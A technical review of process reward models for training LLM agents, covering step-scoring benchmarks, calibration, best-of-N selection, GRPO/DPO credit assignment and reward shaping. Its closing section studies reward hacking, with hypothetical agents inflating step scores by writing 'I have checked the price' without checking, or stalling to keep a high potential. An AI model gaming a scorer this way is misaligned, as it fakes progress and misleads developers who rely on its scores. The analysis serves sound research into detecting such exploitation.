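Two benchmarks from 2026 cover agents that call programs such as file systems and booking services. For *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 984 histories, each with a correct action and a plausible wrong one. For some, they followed a reference solution and sampled a different action at one step. For others, they let an agent run freely, kept the failed attempts, and had a language model find the first wrong step and propose a correction. The second method tests the scorer on histories an agent produced by itself.

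Guessing would score 50%. Web-Shepherd scores 49.2% and three scorers built for mathematics score between 50.8% and 52.8%, so neither web nor mathematics training transferred to tool use. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 75.1% and GPT-5 scores 74.4%. Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter scorer, trained with GRPO, scores highest at 78.6%, but its lead depends on BFCL, one of the four sources and the origin of some of its training data. On BFCL, the scorer gets 86.4%, against 45.9% for Claude and 44.1% for GPT-5. On the two sources it didn't train on, it scores 84.7% and 73.3%, while Claude scores 91.5% and 93.0%.

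The low scores on BFCL may partly reflect rules that are easy to miss. In one example, the copy command works only within the current folder, so the obvious command is wrong and the agent has to change folders first. But GPT-5 disagreed with more than half of the BFCL labels, which is odd because it was one of three models that had voted on whether the labels were right. Those results therefore deserve some caution.

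The other benchmark, *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests scorers on every step of an attempt. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts by five models. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it. Two annotators labelled each attempt separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

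An attempt's outcome is a poor guide to whether its individual steps were correct. In failed BFCL attempts, 64.3% of steps were labeled correct, and in successful HotpotQA attempts, 14.0% were labeled wrong.

Fan and colleagues found that language models tend to give positive labels and have trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones. Accuracy alone can hide this bias. Based on the published label shares, a scorer that called every step correct would match roughly 63% of the labels, while three strong models that gave the annotators reference labels matched 67% to 72%. Agents can also raise their share of correct steps by giving up early, as the weakest of the five did, so Fan and colleagues also measure whether a scorer finds the first error.

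### Accuracy over a whole trajectory

A scorer with high step accuracy can still make at least one error in most long tasks. If it is right 90% of the time on each of twenty independent decisions, it has a 12% chance of being right on all of them (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each decision.

The WebArena part of WebRewardBench shows the difference on much shorter tasks. The reported percentages imply that it has 20 tasks, averaging about three and a half steps each.

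| Scorer | Mean reciprocal rank | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 0.344 | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 0.600 | 15% |
| GPT-4o, with checklist | 0.697 | 15% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 0.978 | 85% |

Kim and colleagues highlight the comparison between 85% and 5%, but the 5% is for a model without the checklist that Web-Shepherd had. Web-Shepherd's two figures are consistent with three errors in 69 steps, each in a different task. If it made independent errors at that rate, it would get every step right in about 41% of twenty-step tasks.

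Real errors tend to cluster, which makes trajectory accuracy higher than this calculation suggests. An agent doesn't need a perfect scorer, since it can recover from some mistakes, but trajectory accuracy counts every mistake as a failure. Developers should therefore also check accuracy on just the steps that the agent can't undo.

### Calibration

Ranking tests check only the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose the true action values for three kettle steps are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A scorer that gives them 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01 ranks them perfectly, but training on those scores would barely favor the first step over the second and would discourage the third too strongly.

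A scorer of action values is calibrated if, for example, the agent succeeds about 80% of the time after steps scored at about 0.8. To test this, developers can take 400 such steps, have the agent finish the task from each, and count the successes. The standard error of the measured success rate is then about two percentage points. A Bradley-Terry scorer's individual scores have no absolute meaning, so developers can instead check whether judges choose the favoured step in about 80% of the pairs where the scorer gives that step an 80% chance of being chosen.

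A scorer can be perfectly calibrated without separating good steps from bad ones. For example, if the agent succeeds on 64% of tasks, a scorer that gives every step 0.64 can be perfectly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the agent, because a better agent will succeed more often from the same steps. None of the metrics described for the four benchmarks measures calibration.

### Best-of-N with a fixed agent

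The next test keeps the agent's policy fixed and uses the scorer to choose among the steps the agent proposes. This measures true success and tests the scorer on this particular agent's steps. An agent that analyses files in a sandbox, unlike one that shops on a live website, can produce several complete solutions for the scorer to choose from.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (April 2026) ran this test on data-analysis agents, starting with three general scorers. The scorers improved on a single attempt, but none beat a majority vote among the agent's answers. The study found two kinds of mistake.

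The scorers missed silent errors, where code runs normally but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The program saved an image without an error and a scorer marked the step correct, but the zone wasn't in the image.

The scorers also gave low scores to sound exploratory steps, even in attempts that ended with the correct answer. For example, an agent that hasn't seen a file may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right name. Filtering by these scores would discard attempts in which the agent was about to recover.

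The study's own scorer, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and can run code to check a result or query other models about images and documents. It gives a score of 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a step with an error the agent can correct, and 0 to a step with an irrecoverable error. The table shows accuracy on DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, when each scorer chose among N solutions from Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

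| How the answer was chosen | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-235B scores its own solutions | 35.6% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

Choosing at random would give about the same accuracy at every N. The smaller mathematics scorer got worse as N grew, so it must have given its highest scores disproportionately to wrong solutions. DataPRM clearly beat the general scorers. Its lead over the simpler methods is less certain, since at N = 16 it solved 184 of 450 tasks, compared with 171 for majority voting and 179 for the agent's own scores.

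A version of DataPRM that couldn't run code solved 175 tasks. Running code raised this to 179, and the three-level score raised it to 184. The four-task gain from running code is weak evidence for the study's claim that interaction with the environment is critical. DataPRM also uses about three times as many tokens as GenPRM.

Even an unbiased scorer will, on average, overrate the candidate it scores highest. Suppose sixteen candidates are equally good and the scoring errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation 0.1. The largest of sixteen standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the top score is about 0.18 too high. The excess is about 0.10 with four candidates and 0.32 with a thousand.

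When the candidates are equally good, scoring errors don't make the choice worse, but they make the top score a poor forecast of success. If one candidate is better than the other fifteen by 0.1, the same scorer would prefer it to any one of them 76% of the time, but would rank it first among all sixteen only about 26% of the time. Developers should therefore test best-of-N at several values of N and judge the result by true success, not by the chosen candidates' scores.

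### A short training run

Best-of-N can't show how the agent's behaviour will change during training, so the last test is a short training run. The developers regularly test the agent on tasks outside the training set and check the outcomes without using the scorer. They also train a second agent on outcome rewards alone for comparison. If the average step score rises while the true success rate stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning to exploit the scorer.

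*Rewarding the Scientific Process* trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, using a reward that was half outcome and half average step score. The agent reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis tasks, and beat the agent trained only on outcomes. Its training reward also kept rising after the other agent's levelled off at about 200 updates, but the two rewards measure different things, so the test accuracies are better evidence. Because half the reward came from true outcomes, the result doesn't show that the step scores would be safe to train on alone.

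A short run also can't rule out over-optimisation, which can follow a period of real improvement and may not start until after the test ends.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict success?

A scorer's accuracy on ToolPRMBench predicts, to some extent, how much it helps in search. Li and colleagues used different scorers to choose among eight candidates on two of their four task sources, and found a strong positive correlation between this accuracy and the agent's improvement. Scorers with an accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse.

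The web results are less orderly. The next table combines figures from Kim, Zhang, Peng and their colleagues. It compares step accuracy on WebPRMBench's WebArena histories with success on WebArena-Lite, where the scorer chose among five actions at each step. Success is an average over five websites.

| Scorer | Step accuracy | Success with GPT-4o-mini as agent | Success with GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
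| None | – | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.7% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 43.9% | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebArbiter's first-stage data | 68.2% | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SurfPRM's data | 70.7% | 36.3% | 46.1% |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion | 68.7% | 40.5% | 47.0% |

Web-Shepherd has the lowest step accuracy, yet it helped both agents far more than GPT-4o-mini did. The figures come from separate experiments, and differences of a few points are within the noise. But Web-Shepherd also beat GPT-4o-mini by about ten points or more in Kim and colleagues' own runs, so differences in software can't explain the whole gap. One possible reason for the mismatch is that step accuracy treats all errors alike, even though approving a wrong purchase can end the task and confusing two useful links does little harm.

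The papers that introduced these web benchmarks and ToolPRMBench don't measure how well a scorer's accuracy predicts the success of an agent trained on its scores. Zhang and colleagues leave the use of WebArbiter in training an open question, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested the ability to tell actions apart. There are two reasons to expect accuracy to predict success less well when the scores are used for training than when they are used for search.

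The steps in a benchmark come from policies other than the one being trained. WebPRMBench takes its histories from the shortest successful attempts, with any detours corrected by annotators, so it rarely tests whether a scorer can pick the right step after a mistake. Its rejected actions come from a range of older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues removed any that might have worked. The benchmark therefore contains few choices between two workable steps, which a competent agent will often face.

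The second is that training makes the agent more likely to take steps the scorer overrates. Suppose the scorer overrates clicking on anything labelled "best seller" by 0.5, the agent makes that click at one history in a thousand, and every other step gets the same score. If training maximises the score minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the click by exp(0.5/β). Its probability rises from 0.1% to 13% with β = 0.1, and to 96% with β = 0.05. If the click were equally rare in a benchmark the size of WebPRMBench, it would appear about once, and getting it wrong would lower the scorer's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

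## Updating the agent with the scores

Once a scorer has passed these tests, developers can use it in three ways. In best-of-N, the scorer picks one of the agent's proposed steps, and the agent doesn't change. In a preference update, the scorer ranks two steps the agent might take, and training makes the better one more likely. In a policy-gradient update, each step of an attempt gets an advantage, and training makes the step more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Best-of-N and preference updates need only the order of the scores, while a policy-gradient update also uses their size.

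### Choosing steps without training

On the kettle shop's results page, the agent opens the $27 kettle half the time, and its average chance of success is 0.64. Suppose it samples four steps independently from its policy and a perfect scorer picks the best. At least one of the four opens the $27 kettle 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), which raises the average chance of success to 0.79. Sixteen proposals would raise it only to 0.80, the action value of the best step this agent ever proposes.

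A larger N can't get past that ceiling. If the agent never proposes filtering the results by price, the scorer can't choose that step. Best-of-N also takes a lot of compute to run, because the agent has to generate N steps, and the scorer has to read them, at every turn for as long as the agent is in use. Training takes more compute at first, but afterwards the agent needs to generate only one step per turn.

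### Training on ranked pairs

Online DPO starts from a history in a recorded attempt. The agent samples two possible next steps, the scorer decides which is better, and training lowers the loss

L = −ln sigmoid(β ln [π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)] − β ln [π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)]),

where a⁺ is the step with the higher score, a⁻ is the other step, and π_ref is the fixed reference copy of the agent. The agent carries out neither step, so this stage needs no access to the shop. "Online" means that the pairs come from the agent as it currently is. As training changes what the agent proposes, the comparisons change too, which doesn't happen with a fixed set of pairs.

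Suppose the two steps are opening the $27 kettle (probability 0.5) and searching again (0.3), and the scorer gives the first a higher score. At the start, the agent and the reference copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training moves the agent's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.44 with β = 1.

The loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the scores. A pair scored 0.80 and 0.79 changes the agent as much as a pair scored 0.80 and 0.10, even though the first ranking may be only noise.

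Many pairs also contain the same action twice. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the kettle agent samples the same action both times in 38% of pairs. In those pairs, the scorer can rank only the reasoning that precedes the action. Such pairs become more common as the agent puts more probability on one action, so online DPO has fewer and fewer pairs with different actions to compare unless something keeps the samples varied.

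### An advantage for each step

A policy-gradient method changes the agent's parameters in proportion to

Σ A_t ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t),

where the sum runs over the steps of an attempt and ∇ ln π is the direction in which step a_t becomes more likely. A positive advantage A_t moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the other way. GRPO with outcome rewards uses the same advantage for every step of an attempt, which can be a lot of steps. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

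Step scores enter through a second term:

total advantage = outcome advantage + w × step advantage.

The weight w controls how much the step scores count. iStar combines its two kinds of advantage this way, and so does a video-editing experiment described in the next section.

Here is the calculation for four attempts to buy the kettle, two of which succeed. In each attempt, the agent takes one step at the results page, and the scorer scores it. To get each advantage, we subtract the average of the four values from the attempt's own value and divide by their sample standard deviation, which is 0.577 for the outcomes and 0.342 for the step scores. The weight is 0.5.

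| Attempt | Outcome | Outcome advantage | Step score | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.87 | 0.9 | +1.02 | +1.38 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.87 | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.79 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.87 | 0.7 | +0.44 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.87 | 0.1 | −1.32 | −1.52 |

With outcomes alone, training would reinforce the steps in attempts 1 and 2 equally and discourage those in attempts 3 and 4 equally. Adding the step term makes training reinforce attempt 1's step much more than attempt 2's, and discourage attempt 4's step more than twice as strongly as attempt 3's.

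However, it doesn't reverse any of the signs. The scorer rates attempt 3's step as better than average, perhaps because the agent opened the right listing and then forgot to choose the colour, but training still makes that step less likely. The sign would change only with a weight above about 2, which would also increase the effect of the scorer's errors. iStar lost most of its benefit on WebShop when its weight was 2.

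Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between the steps' scores. Scores of 0.509, 0.505, 0.507 and 0.501 give exactly the same step advantages as the scores in the table, so small differences in score affect the update as much as large ones.

### What a sum of scores rewards

In the table, each step receives only its own score. Other algorithms also credit a step with the rewards that come after it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and uses the predictions to calculate advantages. If developers use step scores as the rewards in such an algorithm, the agent learns to maximise their sum. This can reward the agent for taking extra steps, as summing action values does.

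Suppose inspecting a product page earns 0.3 and buying the right kettle earns 1. An attempt that inspects one page and buys the kettle earns 1.3, while one that inspects ten pages and buys nothing earns 3. The best policy under this reward is to keep inspecting pages until the steps run out, even if each step is useful and scored fairly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of added rewards to the form of the reward, and described a form that avoids them. It is called potential-based shaping. Developers assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the ordinary reward

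F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. A natural choice for the potential is the estimated chance of success.

Suppose the results page has a potential of 0.2 and a product page 0.5. Without discounting (γ = 1), opening the product page gives a reward of 0.3 and going back gives −0.3, so ten round trips add up to zero. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials also cancel, which leaves Φ(end) − Φ(start). With γ = 0.9, opening the page gives 0.25 and going back gives −0.29 after discounting, so each round trip has a slightly negative total.

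The best policy is the same with and without the shaping reward under these conditions:

- Developers add the shaping reward to the outcome reward instead of replacing it. If every ending has the same potential, the shaping reward alone gives all attempts at a task the same total, so it can't tell the agent what to achieve.
- The potential depends only on the state, and the shaping formula uses the same discount as the training.
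- A state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves. Retraining the scorer between those two moments breaks the cancellation.
- In tasks that end, every ending has a potential of zero. Suppose instead that an agent runs out of steps with the kettle in its basket and keeps a potential of 0.85. If trying to buy the kettle succeeds only 80% of the time, the agent would earn more by stalling.

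For a language-model agent, the state is the whole history, so going back to the results page doesn't restore the earlier state. A learned potential might give the page a higher value on the second visit, and the round trip would then produce a positive reward. The total for the attempt still depends only on where it starts and ends, so lower rewards later would offset the gain.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to all changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Neither result guarantees that training will find the best policy, and a misleading potential can slow training considerably.

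### Choudhury's training loop

Choudhury's AgentPRM, from February 2025, avoids adding up scores altogether. Its scorer estimates the action value, which already includes everything expected to follow, and the update only compares steps at the same history. The method trains the scorer and the agent in turns:

1. The current agent attempts the training tasks many times.
2. The label for a step is the average return of the attempts that took it from the same history.
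3. The scorer learns to predict these labels.
4. Online DPO updates the agent so that it takes steps with higher predicted values, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the attempts.

The new agent then starts the next round. Step 4 aims for the policy π that maximises

E[Q(s, a)] − β KL(π || π_previous),

where E is the average over the recorded histories and the agent's own steps. The exact solution multiplies each step's previous probability by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The following table applies this to the kettle agent twice with β = 0.2, keeping the action values fixed for simplicity.

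| Candidate step | Action value | Initial probability | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the $27 kettle | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Open the $34 kettle | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Search again | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Penalising distance from the previous policy lets the agent keep improving, but keeps each round close to the behaviour that the scorer learned from. Choudhury chose this penalty because the scorer becomes less accurate as the agent moves away from that behaviour. If the penalty had pulled the agent towards its initial policy in both rounds, the second round would have changed nothing. Online DPO only approximates the solution in the table, because it uses the ranking of the scores but not their size. The action values change as the agent does, so the scorer needs retraining after each round.

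Choudhury ran three rounds on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters for both the agent and the scorer. The initial agent had learned by imitation. The table shows success on tasks unlike those in training. For best-of-16, he used a scorer trained on the previous agent's attempts, except in the first row, where he used one trained on the initial agent's own attempts.

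| Agent | On its own | With best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The percentages correspond to 134 tasks, so the agent went from 87 successes to 118. That improvement is much too large to be noise, and so is most of the gain from round 2, but the three extra tasks in round 3 could be noise. Best-of-16 added only four successes for the initial agent but 14 for the agent after round 1. The scorer was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the candidates it chose from.

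The agent's success rate rose during each round and then levelled off. Choudhury attributes the levelling off to over-optimisation, and the next section covers a run that he continued until success fell. Each time, retraining the scorer on fresh attempts let the agent improve further. Most of the gain in round 1 came after 150 updates, but in round 2 it came earlier. He says this is because the second scorer had been trained on more successful attempts.

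He also tested two changes to round 1 without changing the scorer. In the first, he took half of the histories for the update from an expert's attempts, which exposed the agent to more situations that lead to success. The success rate peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%. In the second, he instructed the agent to form a strategy before acting, such as a guess about where an object might be. He removed this instruction for training, so the agent learned to produce the resulting steps without it. The success rate peaked at 84%. Both are single runs, but they suggest that the choice of histories and candidates can matter as much as the scorer's accuracy.

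A further experiment addressed noisy scores. With a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent started at about 64%, fell to 32% and then climbed back. Choudhury replaced the scorer's targets with

(1 − α) Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where π is the agent, μ is a reference policy that succeeds 65% of the time, and α = 0.5. Training became steady and the agent reached 82%, well above the reference policy. He calls this process reward shaping, but the guarantee from potential-based shaping doesn't carry over, because he adds the advantage to the action value instead of to the reward. At any one history, the new target ranks steps by a weighted average of their values for the agent and for the reference policy, so it can prefer a step that is worse for the agent. The comparison is also uneven, since the reference policy's values came from 70,000 additional attempts.

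The amount of data behind the main results is unclear. Choudhury gives 10,000 attempts per round when he introduces the results, but 70,000 when he compares the same success rates with InversePRM's. The trained agent beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 76.1% with the same prompt and no training on the task. Newer models can do better without such training. In tests from October 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 95.1% on unseen ALFWorld tasks with prompting alone.

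The study does not compare the loop with GRPO or PPO trained on outcome rewards from the same number of attempts, so it shows that the loop works but not that the agent needed a learned scorer.

### The process reward inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026) gave a theoretical reason to doubt that need. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, they proved that GRPO with only outcome rewards is equivalent to an algorithm that rewards individual steps.

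In the earlier example, the four attempts had outcomes 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gave outcome advantages of +0.87 for each success and −0.87 for each failure. Suppose the first three attempts begin with exactly the same text, in which the agent opens the $27 kettle. GRPO rewards that step twice and penalizes it once, for a total of +0.87, or +0.29 per attempt. If we instead reward the step directly with the average outcome of the three attempts, 0.67, then subtracting the group's average of 0.5 and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.577 also gives +0.29. The outcome advantages therefore already include the averaging that a step label from sampled continuations would provide.

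The proof holds only if the algorithm makes one update per batch of attempts and gives every token in the group equal weight. Both conditions are common. The result is also trivial unless attempts share their opening text, because a step that occurs in only one attempt gets that attempt's outcome as its reward. Sullivan and Koller found plenty of overlap when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Agents' attempts may overlap less, because an agent that makes the same click in two attempts often words its reasoning about it differently, and the overlap ends at the first different word.

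Even where attempts overlap, an average over three outcomes is a very noisy estimate of a step's value. A learned scorer can pool evidence from thousands of similar histories, which GRPO's hidden averages can't do. The equivalence shows that outcome rewards provide some step-level information, but not that they provide as much as a good scorer does.

Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in the hidden step rewards. The update weights a step in proportion to the number of attempts that share it, and a successful attempt can become less likely because its opening also appears in several failures. Their modified algorithm, λ-GRPO, corrects this imbalance. They report higher accuracy on reasoning benchmarks and roughly twice the training speed.

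### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GiGPO extracts more training signal from the same attempts by matching identical states instead of identical text. If several attempts reach the same product page, by whatever route, it compares their outcomes from that point on. To calculate a step's advantage, it subtracts the average for that page from the attempt's discounted outcome and divides the result by the standard deviation. It adds this to the outcome advantage with a fixed weight, as in the formula above.

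Such estimates can have the wrong sign. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which the agent had to buy a three-pack of meat snacks in a particular flavour. In two attempts, the agent clicked on the right flavour on the same page. It finished one attempt in 8 steps, but browsed further in the other and finished in 23. Discounting made the slower success worth less, so GiGPO gave the same correct click an advantage of +3.33 in the first attempt and −1.51 in the second.

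AdaStep reduces the weight on the step advantage at states where the outcome depends mostly on later events. The best weight for a state, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is

w(s) = Var[Q(s, a)] / Var[R | s],

where Var[Q(s, a)] is the variance in action value across the steps the agent takes there, and Var[R | s] is the total variance in the outcome. At the kettle agent's results page, the action values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.036. The outcome, which is a success 64% of the time, has a variance of 0.230. The weight is therefore only 0.16, even though the choice at this page matters a good deal. The rest of the variation comes from what happens afterwards.

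In the WebShop example, AdaStep makes both advantages positive, at +1.07 and +0.35. It can't remove every error, however. In a household task that required cooling a pot, one of four attempts that washed the pot went on to succeed. AdaStep cut the credit for washing it in that attempt from 4.13 to 0.86, but the step deserved no credit because washing a pot doesn't cool it.

Wang and colleagues averaged three training runs for each result. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of their three models. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

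| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | AdaStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld (unseen tasks) | 64.6 | 64.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 38.8 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld (unseen tasks) | 81.0 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

AdaStep beat GiGPO in every comparison, by 0.54 to 9.36 points. The smaller gains, including those of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and WebShop, are within the spread between runs. The 7-billion-parameter model's gains on those two tasks are clearly larger than the spread. In tests with one fixed weight for all states, moderate weights improved results and large ones made them worse.

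The weight formula needs at least two different steps at a state and at least two outcomes for each. When a state has less data than this, as many do, Wang and colleagues use a weight of 1, which worked better in their tests than 0 or the average weight. This choice is hard to reconcile with the theory, because it gives full weight to estimates based on very little evidence.

Methods of this kind stop helping when attempts rarely reach comparable states. Two agents researching a question on the web may never see the same page of results. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Gemma4-E4B, on research questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tools. The model answered 23.4% correctly before training, 34.3% after GRPO and 13.3% after GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO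 improved on GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% against 33.3%) but not with an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Credit from the agent or its environment

Yin and colleagues' own method uses the agent's citations to judge which steps mattered. When the history gets too long, the agent summarizes it and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. In successful attempts, training multiplies the advantage of a cited turn by a weight above 1. It removes this boost if the agent also cites a similar turn in failed attempts, and increases it if the agent cites similar turns in several successful attempts but no failed ones. Turns that the agent cites repeatedly, but only in failed attempts, get a larger penalty. Two searches count as similar if they return mostly the same documents, which is a looser requirement than GiGPO's identical states.

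On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit reached 47.0% with the 32-billion-parameter model. An agent that wrote summaries but gave all turns equal credit reached 36.9%, so the citations and weights account for about ten points. This is a better comparison than GRPO's 33.3%, because the GRPO agent couldn't summarise its history. Even this gain is uncertain, since the test set has only 83 questions. The method also depends on comparing attempts. Without the penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 34.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter model learned to search excessively and never settle on an answer.

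In some environments, the response to a step shows whether it worked. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, wrote lists of phrases for ALFWorld, so that "Nothing happens" counts against a step and "You pick up" counts in its favour. A run of steps without progress gets a further penalty. The score adjusts the step's return by a limited factor. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 96.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for GiGPO. On WebShop it scored 78.9%, above GiGPO's 78.4% but below the 80.3% of GraphGPO, another method without a learned scorer.

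The phrases are easy to write for a game with a few fixed responses, but a shop's web page seldom has text indicating that a click was a good idea. The method also multiplies the return, so if the only reward is for success, a good step in a failed attempt still gets a return of zero.

*AttnSR* (2026), from November 2026, takes its signal from the agent's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier text. It traces attention backwards from the final step to estimate how much later steps relied on each earlier one. The reward for step k is

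0.25 × C × (R − R̄) × p_k,

where R is the outcome, R̄ is a running average of outcomes, p_k is the step's share of the attention, and C is a confidence between 0 and 1 that falls when the attention is diffuse or the model's layers disagree. If the attempt succeeds, the average is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.5, all the intermediate steps together receive 0.05. A step with a 40% share gets 0.02.

The step rewards in one attempt cannot add up to more than 0.25. Ten extra inspections would split the same amount into smaller rewards, so this method doesn't have the summing problem in its usual form. The method still changes the total reward, and *AttnSR* acknowledges that the best policy may change as a result. The rewards for all intermediate steps in an attempt also have the same sign, so a useful step in a failed attempt gets a penalty, which is larger if later steps relied on it.

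*AttnSR* compares a learned scorer with outcome-only training, which few papers do. All the agents below are based on Qwen2.5-7B and were tested on 274 ALFWorld tasks.

| Source of step credit | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO on outcomes) | 250 | 91.2% |
| Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM, a learned scorer | 252 | 92.0% |
| Fixed weights that rise towards the end | 253 | 92.3% |
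| FlowTracer, also based on attention | 262 | 95.6% |
| TARL, a language model that judges each turn | 265 | 96.7% |
| AttnSR | 266 | 97.1% |

The learned scorer solved only two more tasks than outcome-only PPO, which is well within the noise. But TARL, which also uses a separate model to evaluate steps, did as well as AttnSR. The table is therefore evidence against one learned scorer in one environment, not against scoring steps with a separate model. *AttnSR* also reports only one training run per method and uses its own adaptations of the competing methods.

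AttnSR's gain over PPO is statistically significant for these two trained agents. AttnSR solved 20 tasks that PPO failed, and PPO solved 4 that AttnSR failed. On ScienceWorld, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, which is not significant after correction for testing three environments. On WebShop, success rose from 40.2% to 41.0%, but the average score fell from 70.7 to 69.7. *AttnSR* suggests that assigning credit to individual steps matters less in short tasks, since PPO's WebShop attempts averaged only six steps. Task length can't be the whole explanation, because GiGPO beat GRPO on WebShop by more than eleven points with the same 7-billion-parameter model in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

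## When the agent exploits the scorer

Training on step scores can lower an agent's true success rate even while the average score keeps rising. The scores may be noisy, the agent may have begun producing histories absent from the scorer's training data, or it may have learned to exploit a particular scoring error. These causes have different remedies, so developers need to know which one is responsible.

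### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the kettle agent's success rate falls from 64% to 50% during training.

One explanation is noise in the scorer's training data. If only two attempts in that data opened the $27 listing, and both happened to fail, the scorer will rate that step too low. It will rate other steps too high. These errors depend on which attempts the scorer learned from, so a second scorer trained on different attempts will make different errors.

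Another possible cause is drift. The agent may have started comparing kettles on a wish-list page that no earlier attempt opened, so the scorer was not trained on any steps from it. The scorer still ranks the old agent's steps as well as before, but ranks the new agent's steps much less accurately.

The agent may also be exploiting a systematic error in the scorer. If the scorer overrates any step whose reasoning includes "I have checked the price", the agent can learn to write this at every step without checking anything. Its average score then rises while its success rate falls, and the overrated steps share a feature, in this case the phrase.

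| Failure | Distinguishing sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors go in both directions and change with the training sample | Train a second scorer on different attempts and compare |
| Drift | The scorer is accurate on the old agent's steps but not on the new agent's | Label a fresh sample of steps |
| Exploitation | Scores rise while success falls, and the overrated steps share a pattern | Read the highest-scoring steps from failed attempts |

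Noise, drift and exploitation can occur together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relates the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that are rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. Drift can therefore lead an agent to errors in the scorer that it then exploits. Noise can become exploitable too, because a trained scorer doesn't change between updates. If it overrates a listing by chance, it will do so on every visit until the next update.

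### Scores that rise while success falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and then falls when language models write single responses. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the curve

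true score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β.

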